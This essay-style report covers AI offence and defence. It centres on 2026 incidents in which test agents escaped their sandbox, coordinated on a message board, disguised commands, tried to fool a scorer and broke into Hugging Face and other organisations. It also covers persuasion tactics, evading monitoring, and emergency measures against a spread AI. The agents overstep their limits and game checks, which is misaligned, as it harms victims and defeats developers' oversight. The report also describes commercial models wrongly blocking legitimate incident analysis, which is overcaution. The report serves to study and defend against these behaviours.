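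He expects AI to help defenders with work they can't keep up with today, such as cleaning up old code, installing updates and checking alerts. Defenders can also choose how their systems work. A server can limit how fast anyone copies files or ask a person to confirm before it deletes them, which slows an attacking AI considerably. A defender can run a powerful AI on its own large servers, while an intruder may have to use a small program on the hacked machine or send data to and from it, which monitoring can detect.

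Defenders' work has to be more reliable than attackers'. If an attack fails, the attacker can often try again, but a faulty fix may do as much damage as the attack it was meant to prevent. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Lohn therefore wants funding, benchmarks and news coverage to reward developers whose AI does simple tasks without errors, rather than mainly those who demonstrate new abilities.

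He worries most that AI could become very good at finding new flaws and methods of attack. He wrote before the 2026 tests, and the techniques the Astra models devised in Zero Energy suggest this is beginning to happen. One of his remedies is provably secure software, in which a mathematical proof rules out whole classes of attack. So far only a few small pieces of software and hardware meet this standard.

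Developers have tried to give defenders a head start. OpenAI made the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuse advanced hacking requests, and planned to give defenders wider access with looser restrictions through its Daybreak programme. Anthropic had earlier limited Claude Mythos Preview to the partners in its Project Glasswing, which include technology companies, banks and open-source organisations. According to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic says that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical software and that selected partners are reviewing and repairing them.

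Sceptics have questioned how exceptional this was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* cites their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but GPT-5.5 had safeguards, and attackers may need time to learn to use a new model.

AI has also found flaws in working systems. In weekly sessions, British government teams used leading models to search the government's public code for unknown weaknesses, according to the UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab*. UK AISI let models spend two weeks looking for mistakes in a test copy of its research platform, and its staff then fixed several real problems. These exercises show that defenders can use the same ability as attackers, but not that organisations can install fixes as fast as AI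 finds flaws.

The head start lasts until attackers have an equally good model. UK AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach Astra's level during 2027.

Suppose organisations repair half of the remaining vulnerable machines every two months. After four months, 25 per cent of the machines are still vulnerable, and after seven months about 9 per cent are. If organisations halve the number every two weeks instead, less than half a per cent are still vulnerable after four months. Faster repair therefore matters more than a few extra months of exclusive access. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, not days, and to take offline any systems they can't repair or monitor.

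Defenders also keep some advantage after the open-weight models arrive, because by then they have newer closed models. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if open-weight models lag by four to seven months, the best closed models can handle tasks two to three times as long. Later models improved faster than this. But the newer models don't help organisations that don't use them, and attackers can look for those organisations.

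### Biology

A pathogen copies itself after its release, so an attacker only has to produce it once. Defenders may have to protect billions of people, and they can't patch human bodies as they can patch computers. They have to identify the disease, develop and test a treatment, manufacture it and persuade people to take it, and each of these steps takes far more resources than the release.

A better AI model doesn't necessarily close this gap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable model for predicting proteins may not easily find a cure for something an attacker designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that biology currently favours attack and that AI may increase this advantage.

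Producing a dangerous pathogen still takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people to work with either AI models or the internet alone on tasks resembling parts of the work needed to produce a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). That difference is too small to be meaningful by itself. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was wide, from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

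The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists. It can't exclude a moderate benefit, and it doesn't cover the much better models of late 2026. An uncontrolled AI might also recruit or deceive experts instead of beginners. In either case, it would depend on people and their equipment, which gives defenders a chance to notice the work before anything leaves the laboratory.

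Developers can make some specialised models less useful for such work by removing dangerous material from their training data. UK AISI reported in October 2026 that this works for open-weight protein models without much harm to their other abilities, but that further training may undo the effect. Someone with the weights could therefore train the model on the missing material.

#### What detection, clean air and vaccines could change

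Early detection helps because an epidemic grows exponentially. If infections double every four days, an outbreak found two weeks earlier has about an eleventh as many cases. Hospitals notice a disease when people fall ill, but laboratories that regularly search sewage for unfamiliar genetic material might notice it sooner, particularly if it spreads before symptoms appear.

Clean indoor air could slow the spread of an airborne disease before anyone has identified it. Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light work against many airborne pathogens, including new ones, so defenders don't have to prepare for each separately. This brings them closer to the full coverage that Garfinkel and Dafoe's model requires. But clean air does little against diseases that spread by touch, food or insects.

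Such measures can together end an epidemic even if none of them stops every infection. An epidemic shrinks once R, the average number of people each infected person infects, falls below 1. If R is 3 and cleaner air prevents half of all infections, R falls to 1.5. If a vaccine or good masks then prevented 40 per cent of the rest, R would fall to 0.9 and the epidemic would shrink, though people would still die in the meantime.

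Vaccines may arrive too late to do this alone. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to be able to develop one within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If infections doubled every four days for that long, ten cases would become more than 300 million. If cleaner air and other measures stretched the doubling time to eight days, ten cases would become about 58,000. AI could shorten vaccine design, but trials and manufacturing would still take time.

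An intelligent attacker makes biological defence harder, because it can look for a pathogen that existing tests or vaccines miss. Defences that don't depend on recognising the pathogen are therefore more valuable against a hostile AI than against natural diseases. They could also deter an AI that wants power, because an attack they weakened would reveal the AI's hostility and gain it little.

### Persuasion

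An uncontrolled AI could do a lot by persuading people to help it, such as an employee who can approve a payment or an official who can delay a shutdown. Persuasion avoids technical defences, and people's weaknesses can't be patched like software. People's vulnerability to threats and manipulation is also one reason they may not have equal bargaining power with AI, even with an equal share of resources.

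Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations show that the AI changed what people did, not only what they told the researchers they believed.

Giving to charity is still very different from knowingly helping a hostile machine. The people in the study had little reason to suspect the request, and nobody warned them against the AI or argued the other side. The result applies best to small favours that seem harmless. An AI could combine many of these without telling any of its helpers the whole plan.

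Honest persuaders may be at some disadvantage. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Training models for persuasion made them up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the methods that worked best tended to make the models' claims less accurate. An aligned AI that has to tell the truth can't use some of these methods.

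AI can weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that answered their specific arguments. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Defenders could use AI in the same way to answer false claims, if people are willing to talk to it.

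The number of attempts matters more here than whether any one conversation succeeds. If an AI needs one person's help and each person it asks has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing, asking 200 people gives it an 87 per cent chance that at least one will agree. But up to 199 of them could refuse and report it, so an AI would do better to approach people it had reason to think would keep quiet.

Organisations can protect important decisions without making anyone harder to persuade, by requiring more than one person to approve them. If two particular employees must both approve a payment, and the AI has a 1 per cent chance of persuading each, it gets approval about once in 10,000 attempts. Like the earlier calculation for layered defences, this assumes that the two chances are independent. They aren't if the second employee trusts the first, or if both ask the same AI assistant for advice.

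Rules of this kind work for payments and passwords but not for public opinion, because an AI could gradually persuade voters to give AI systems more power without anyone breaking a rule. The outcome then depends on whether people hear competing arguments and whether the AI systems they ask for advice share its misaligned aims.

### Physical force

An AI can use force only through machines and people it controls. An AI that has escaped onto rented servers would have to buy, build or hack weapons. An AI that an army has already connected to its drones starts in a far stronger position.

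Adding weapons on both sides doesn't always end up favouring the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a simple model of missile defence in which A missiles face D interceptors. Each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and each missile that gets through hits with probability Q. The expected number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

Let P be 80 per cent and Q be 1, with two interceptors for every missile. If the attacker fires 100 missiles, 4 hit on average. If it fires 1,000 and the defender has 2,000 interceptors, 40 hit. The defender has kept up with the attacker's spending but suffers ten times as much damage. Adding interceptors doesn't close the last gaps in a missile defence, as finding every software flaw does in computing, because some interceptors always miss and too many in the air would get in each other's way.

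Drone swarms might eventually favour defenders. Defensive drones can hover around a target, coordinate and fight several opponents in turn, so a large enough swarm might cover every approach. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain. Until swarms are that large, their growth would probably help attackers, especially if cheap drones can use up a defender's expensive ammunition.

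#### Whether AI could kill everyone

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025), in RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They couldn't describe a scenario in which extinction was certain, but they couldn't rule it out.

Nuclear war seemed the least likely of the three to kill everyone. People live in too many places for the existing warheads to reach all of them, and the researchers didn't expect the smoke and radiation to kill the survivors. Disease was a more plausible threat, but even a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave about 800,000 people, some of them isolated, and an AI would have to find them. An AI could also try to overheat the planet with very powerful greenhouse gases, but producing enough of them would take so much industry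 that it would be hard to hide.

The researchers identified four things an AI would need in all of these cases. It would have to have extinction as a goal, control important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping while avoiding detection, and keep running without human maintenance. Defenders can work against each of these separately. For example, keeping AI out of the controls of weapons and factories helps even if nobody can tell what the AI's goals are.

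However, causing human extinction is far harder than taking over. Whether the survivors were 800,000 scattered people or several billion who depend on machines for food, they might not be able to take power back from AI systems. The analysis is therefore reassuring about how quickly and easily AI could kill everyone, but much less reassuring about whether humans could permanently lose control.

#### Electricity and spare parts

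An AI attacker would depend on physical infrastructure that can fail. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips needs roughly 150 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small power station produces, and its backup generators usually have fuel for a few days at most. If an AI caused a war or pandemic that kept power workers at home, it might lose the electricity it runs on.

The AI's hardware would also wear out. If a tenth of the chips failed every year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone after about six and a half years. Making new ones requires some of the most complicated factories in the world, with suppliers in many countries. To keep running, the AI would need people to continue this work until robots could replace them.

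This protects people best against large AI systems that act early. A server with eight H100s uses about as much electricity as eight average American homes, so a few copies of an AI could keep running through a crisis that shut down every large data centre. They couldn't do much with so little compute, but they could wait. The protection also weakens as companies automate power stations, mines and chip factories, which they will probably do for ordinary commercial reasons and with the help of aligned AI.

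## How the AI agents that escaped in 2026 were found and stopped

Several times in 2026, AI agents got into real organisations' computers when they were supposed to be taking a test. The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its defenders faced hundreds of uncontrolled agents at once, although the agents were only trying to pass their test and their developer could switch them off.

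OpenAI, which had developed the agents, and Hugging Face both published accounts of the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) provide a third in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked for METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI decided which dates they could investigate and could remove confidential details from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from omissions that they point out.

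### Impossible tasks and missed warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to measure what they could do. OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

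Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since not every flaw gives an attacker a way in. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, have never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. When these agents couldn't solve a task, they looked for another way to pass.

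Similar behaviour had started months earlier. In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking for it on a shared server that supplied software. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had used a weakness in the server to reach the internet. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access. Training sometimes rewarded agents that got round obstacles in this way, which made them more likely to do it again.

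On 27 June, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop the test. The agents' activity overwhelmed the server late on 4 July. The next day, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to the server, took it offline and cancelled the agents' passwords. They had a rebuilt server running by 6 July, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out.

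Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July. Rebuilding the server had erased their messages and closed some weaknesses. But the research model had trained while the earlier message board existed, and its agents soon found a new way to leave notes.

### How 1,200 agents came to share a message board

On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help on the rebuilt server. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had taken part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

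Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate their flags, and they could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw, so hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, and the scorer didn't read the agents' records.

The agents organised this work themselves. One agent with a large computing budget divided up the research and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments that might help the group but could ruin their own results. In one kind, an agent set up a program to report on the scorer after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so the agent could not benefit from the report.

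The agents cooperated much better than the copies in Yadav and colleagues' game, possibly because they could talk freely and many had the same problem. But some ignored requests to wait, and one accidentally impersonated another, after which agents began signing important messages cryptographically. By 13 July they still hadn't found a general way to fool the imagined scorer.

### The attack and how it ended

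Some agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold records of earlier tests, which could reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that had become public and posted them on the message board. Early on Saturday, 11 July, the same agent found a weakness in the way Hugging Face processed datasets and used it to obtain confidential information.

Hundreds of agents then dropped their other projects to join in. By the afternoon they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access to several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent joined the attack. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task but thought it would help the group. At least one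 agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, because many of them already believed their tasks had no solution. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

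The harm to customers was small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests. But the agents also obtained passwords for the company's databases, messaging system and private network, and copied some of its source code. An AI that wanted to do damage could have done far more with the same access. So the limited harm is better evidence of what these agents wanted than of how well Hugging Face could have protected itself.

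At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all 11 of the attack's main coordinators had gone. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think an external process probably killed the agents unexpectedly. The attack was already winding down when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Hugging Face also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to remove them from a Modal customer's server they had been using as a base. This ended the intrusion, but the earlier shutdown may have done more to slow it.

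### Working out whose agents they were

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then, the company knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not which model the system used or who was running it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI found the answer through a separate break-in on its own network. On 19 July, agents running on another research model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the software server. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but staff didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

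While investigating this, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two while responding to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says this was when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's software server in its own records.

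It therefore took nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face to trace the attack to OpenAI's models, even though both companies wanted to find the cause and shared what they knew. It might have taken much longer if the agents had used different outside accounts or OpenAI had kept quiet. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

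Governments might be less forgiving. Schneier argues that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. He also asks why OpenAI isn't facing charges under American computer crime law, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped onto the internet. Nine days is a long time for two countries to suspect each other of an attack that neither ordered. The channel that the United States and China have begun setting up would be most useful during that period, before anyone had proof.

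### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

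The models had internet access because a testing environment run by an outside organisation was misconfigured, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the break-ins to between April and July. Two of the three victims hadn't noticed them, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

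On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. It recorded 19 such actions across 122 runs, a far higher rate than Anthropic found. However, UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, while most of the models in Anthropic's tests probably never had a chance to misbehave online.

Agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, in June. On 20 September, a configuration error gave an OpenAI model internet access, and the company began its second training pause the same day.

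| Incident | Start | Detection | Disclosure | Who detected it | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role on 21 July) | Hugging Face | Many agents stopped for an unknown reason, and Hugging Face locked out the rest |
| Three break-ins by Anthropic's models | April to July | Late July | 30 July | Anthropic | Unclear |
| UK AISI's tests | Unclear | Unclear | 4 August | UK AISI | Unclear |
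| Medicare portal | June | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | Apparently 20 September | September | Apparently OpenAI | OpenAI stopped training |

In the Hugging Face, Anthropic and UK AISI cases, testers had switched off the models' hacking safeguards. OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that they could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems outside their task. So ordinary customers' agents are probably much less likely to do what the agents in these cases did, but an escaped AI would have no reason to keep such protections.

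### Who noticed, and how late

The table covers seven cases, counting Anthropic's three separately. Developers apparently found four, a victim found one, and an outside tester found one. It is unclear who found the Medicare case. But Anthropic found its three cases only when it reviewed old records after a competitor's announcement, about three months after the earliest of them. The September incident is the only one in which a developer seems to have noticed and stopped its own agent within a day.

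Hugging Face took about two days to detect the intruders and lock them out, and much of that time fell on a weekend. This was quick compared with the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic, but too slow to stop the agents from gaining administrator access, which took them less than a day. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

Other break-ins may have gone unnoticed. If developers discovered half of the break-ins by their own agents, and victims independently noticed a third, then a third of the break-ins would go undiscovered (1/2 × 2/3). The real rates are unknown, and the two chances may not be independent, because an agent that hides well from its victim may also be harder for its developer to spot. The known cases also come mostly from companies and institutes that record their agents' activity, search the records and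 publish what they find, so these cases don't show how often agents escape from organisations that do none of this.

Even good records may be unreliable. In at least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied, or about 7 per cent, agents had disguised actions by making one command look like another. The examples the researchers found were obvious, small-scale tests, and the agents meant to fool the automated scorer rather than human investigators. They didn't disguise their written reasoning, where they often stated openly what they were trying to do. An AI that wanted to hide from people would probably be less open.

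OpenAI now uses AI monitors to read its models' reasoning as well as their actions. It claims its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI is judging the system on an incident it has already studied in detail. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they let the test continue when the monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the attack.

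### AI on the defenders' side

Hugging Face detected the attack partly by using language models to sort through security data. It then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the attackers had done, which passwords they had taken and which of their actions were decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for this analysis, but their safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. Defenders in a live emergency had the same problem as the students whose legitimate requests Campbell and colleagues studied. The company switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines, which also kept stolen passwords from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it.

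Wijk and colleagues also depended on AI, because they couldn't have read all the records in six days. They used about $400,000 in computing credits, mostly to run GPT-5.6 Sol. Their AI analysts missed data, reported nonexistent differences between datasets, and often accepted the attacking agents' view of events. When an attacking agent gave a proposed change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, one analyst failed to make clear that this was malicious.

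GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it was lying to protect the other agents, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. The peer-preservation experiments described earlier give some reason for concern. Having another developer's model check the most important findings would have reduced this risk, though that model might have had similar tendencies.

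### Whether agents kept running outside their developer's computers

OpenAI's account does not mention any agent copying its weights to an outside machine. The agents ran small programs on Hugging Face's servers and on the Modal customer's server, but these programs only carried out commands and sent back results. The models directing them stayed on OpenAI's chips. OpenAI could therefore stop the agents without finding every machine they had broken into, although programs and passwords they left behind could still cause problems.

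Defenders couldn't count on this if an AI had already set up copies of itself elsewhere. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were skilled enough at hacking to make that a serious concern, but the attack doesn't show whether they could have found or paid for suitable chips. METR judged in 2026 that AI agents inside companies could start small unauthorised deployments, but that these would probably not survive an investigation.

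These agents also showed little interest in surviving. Some risked ending their own runs to help others, and when they lost access to Hugging Face, some assumed it was a fault and waited for it to be repaired. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators nevertheless called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

Even inside OpenAI, shutting everything down took time. On 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the research model and closely related models had stopped. They then found one more version, which few people had been using, and shut it down on 29 July. Finding it had taken nine days, although it was on the company's own computers and nothing was known to be hiding it.

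## Emergency measures against an AI that has already spread

OpenAI switched off its agents in July 2026, but a developer couldn't do that to an uncontrolled AI with copies running on other people's machines around the world. Governments facing such an AI might consider measures that would also harm billions of people, and they might have to choose one before they knew who was attacking them.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

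Smith and colleagues designed Robot Insurgency, the RAND crisis exercise described earlier, around this problem. Its four runs took place over two months, starting in spring 2025, and had 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former American officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each run took two hours and was set 12 to 18 months in the future.

The cyberattack at the start of the exercise hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody could tell the players who was responsible. By the time they learned that AI agents were responsible, the agents were taking control of factories. The agents didn't communicate, so the players had to guess the agents' goals.

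The players' plans depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter further Chinese action, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks before the AI spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation.

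Some players therefore suggested steps that would make sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

Whether to stop at these neutral steps depends on how sure the government is and how much harm a delay would do. Suppose mobilising against China would do 10 units of harm if an AI was responsible, and cooperating with China would do 6 if China was responsible. Waiting, which means taking only the neutral steps while investigators work, would do 3 in either case. If p is the chance that China is responsible, mobilising does 10 × (1 − p) units of harm on average and cooperating does 6p. Waiting is the best choice if p is between 50 and 70 per cent. If waiting does more than 3.75 units of harm, it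 is never the best choice. The players reasoned similarly, as uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive responses.

The players got their answer after a week of game time, slightly less than the nine days it took to trace the Hugging Face attack. In seven later RAND games about a Chinese campaign to stir up unrest in the United States, players again struggled to identify the attacker in time to respond.

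Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, players in all four runs wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to shut down infected machines selectively, but thought the government had little ability to do this. It would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, many of them foreign. Some players suggested building physical switches into robots, because a compromised robot might ignore an order to shut down.

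Players in one run pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks they would need to organise a response. In two runs, players discussed whether to ask the public to destroy dangerous machines. Some were in favour, but others feared that people would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by this stage. This is weak evidence about a real crisis, because the scenario assumed the AI's spread and nobody simulated whether the players' measures would work. The exercise is more informative about what the government would lack. Even experienced officials had no plan to follow, no detailed list of what to disconnect first and no quick way to identify the attacker.

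### Nuclear electromagnetic pulse

Vermeer, who also worked on the exercise, examined some of the most extreme options in his RAND paper. He chose measures that could affect the whole world and that the United States might be able to start on its own at short notice.

One emergency measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to destroy the hardware that the AI runs on. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them.

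The fastest part of the pulse can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to produce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal walls would reduce the field tenfold, leaving about 50 volts in the same wire. Concrete and masonry also give some protection, and many modern devices have built-in protection against static electricity. Large data centres might therefore survive better than ordinary homes. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

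Larger bombs wouldn't help much, because the electromagnetic field stops growing above a certain explosive yield. Exploding a weapon higher up would affect a larger area, but more weakly. A single explosion at a suitable height could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would exceed 75 per cent of its maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land, or about 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The atmosphere would also need time to recover between explosions, and Vermeer doesn't know how long.

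A slower part of the pulse could wreck electricity grids. This might stop the AI by cutting off its power, but it would also leave people without the electricity, communications and computers they need to fight it. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, the pulse might harm humanity more than the AI.

Other countries might also respond with nuclear weapons, because American missiles launching and their own infrastructure failing would look like the start of a nuclear war. To prevent retaliation, the United States would have to convince them of its real aim beforehand. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all the necessary conditions would hold. If defenders knew which data centres the AI was using, they could cut the power to those instead, which would do less damage.

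### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown could stop an AI from spreading to new machines and make it harder for its copies to work together. Vermeer considers three ways to attempt one.

**Routing.** The internet consists of roughly 200,000 networks that share information about which addresses they can reach. If all the large backbone providers withdrew this information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of these providers are outside the United States, and there is no official list of them. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might automatically reverse it. An AI might also find routes through smaller networks.

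**Domain names.** The domain name system translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so shutting down the servers is the most practical of the three options. Most name lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored copies of the records had expired. But an AI could save the numerical addresses it needs and do without names. People would find this much harder, so the shutdown might hurt defenders more than the AI.

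**Physical connections.** Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 sites worldwide, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Traffic is highly concentrated, so disabling the 10 to 20 largest of these sites and some important groups of cables could disrupt most of it. But companies also have private cables, and satellites would still work. Vermeer thinks disconnecting the whole internet quickly enough would be physically impossible.

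A partial shutdown would still slow an AI's spread, because copying weights takes much more capacity than sending messages. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which is 119 gigabytes, takes about a minute and a half to send at 10 gigabits a second. Over a 10-megabit satellite link it takes about 26 hours, and the 5-terabyte model imagined earlier would take 46 days. But copies that already exist would still receive orders almost instantly.

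All three methods only contain the AI. Copies that are already running could still control whatever they can reach locally, such as a factory, and defenders would have to find them without the internet. Gruetzemacher therefore separates containment from "threat neutralization", which defenders have to complete before they lift the emergency measures. He warns that a hostile AI could leave dormant copies on many devices and start spreading again once the network returned.

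Removing every copy would require an extremely thorough search. Suppose there are copies on 10,000 machines, and the search has a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each one. It would miss ten on average, and would have only about a 0.005 per cent chance of finding them all. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding them all, it could miss only about one copy in 95,000. Defenders would therefore probably have to restore the internet in stages and watch for surviving copies, while hospitals, payment systems and food suppliers tried to manage without it.

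### Programs that fight the AI

Vermeer also considers releasing other programs to fight the AI. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", is an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would break into computers, copy themselves and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the AI. They would have to change themselves to suit new machines and to survive the AI's attempts to delete them.

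Digital vermin wouldn't have to understand the AI or recognise every copy of it. They would slow down the computers people need, though, and might be hard to remove afterwards. A built-in kill switch would make removal easier, but the AI might discover the switch and use it to remove the vermin. Vermeer therefore treats the switch as optional in a severe enough emergency.

#### The hunter/killer dilemma

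A "hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. This is the closest of Vermeer's options to LeCun's "good AI" that stops the "bad AI". The hunter/killer AI would have to break into computers and stay there, defeat an intelligent, adaptive opponent with a lot of compute, and remain under human control or aligned with people.

Vermeer suspects that no AI built to hunt a rogue AI could be both strong enough and safe enough. One that waits for approval, or that other AI systems can block, may lose to an opponent without such limits. But if people give it the same independence as the rogue AI, they may lose control of it too, and then face a second uncontrolled AI that is designed to break into computers and has large amounts of compute.

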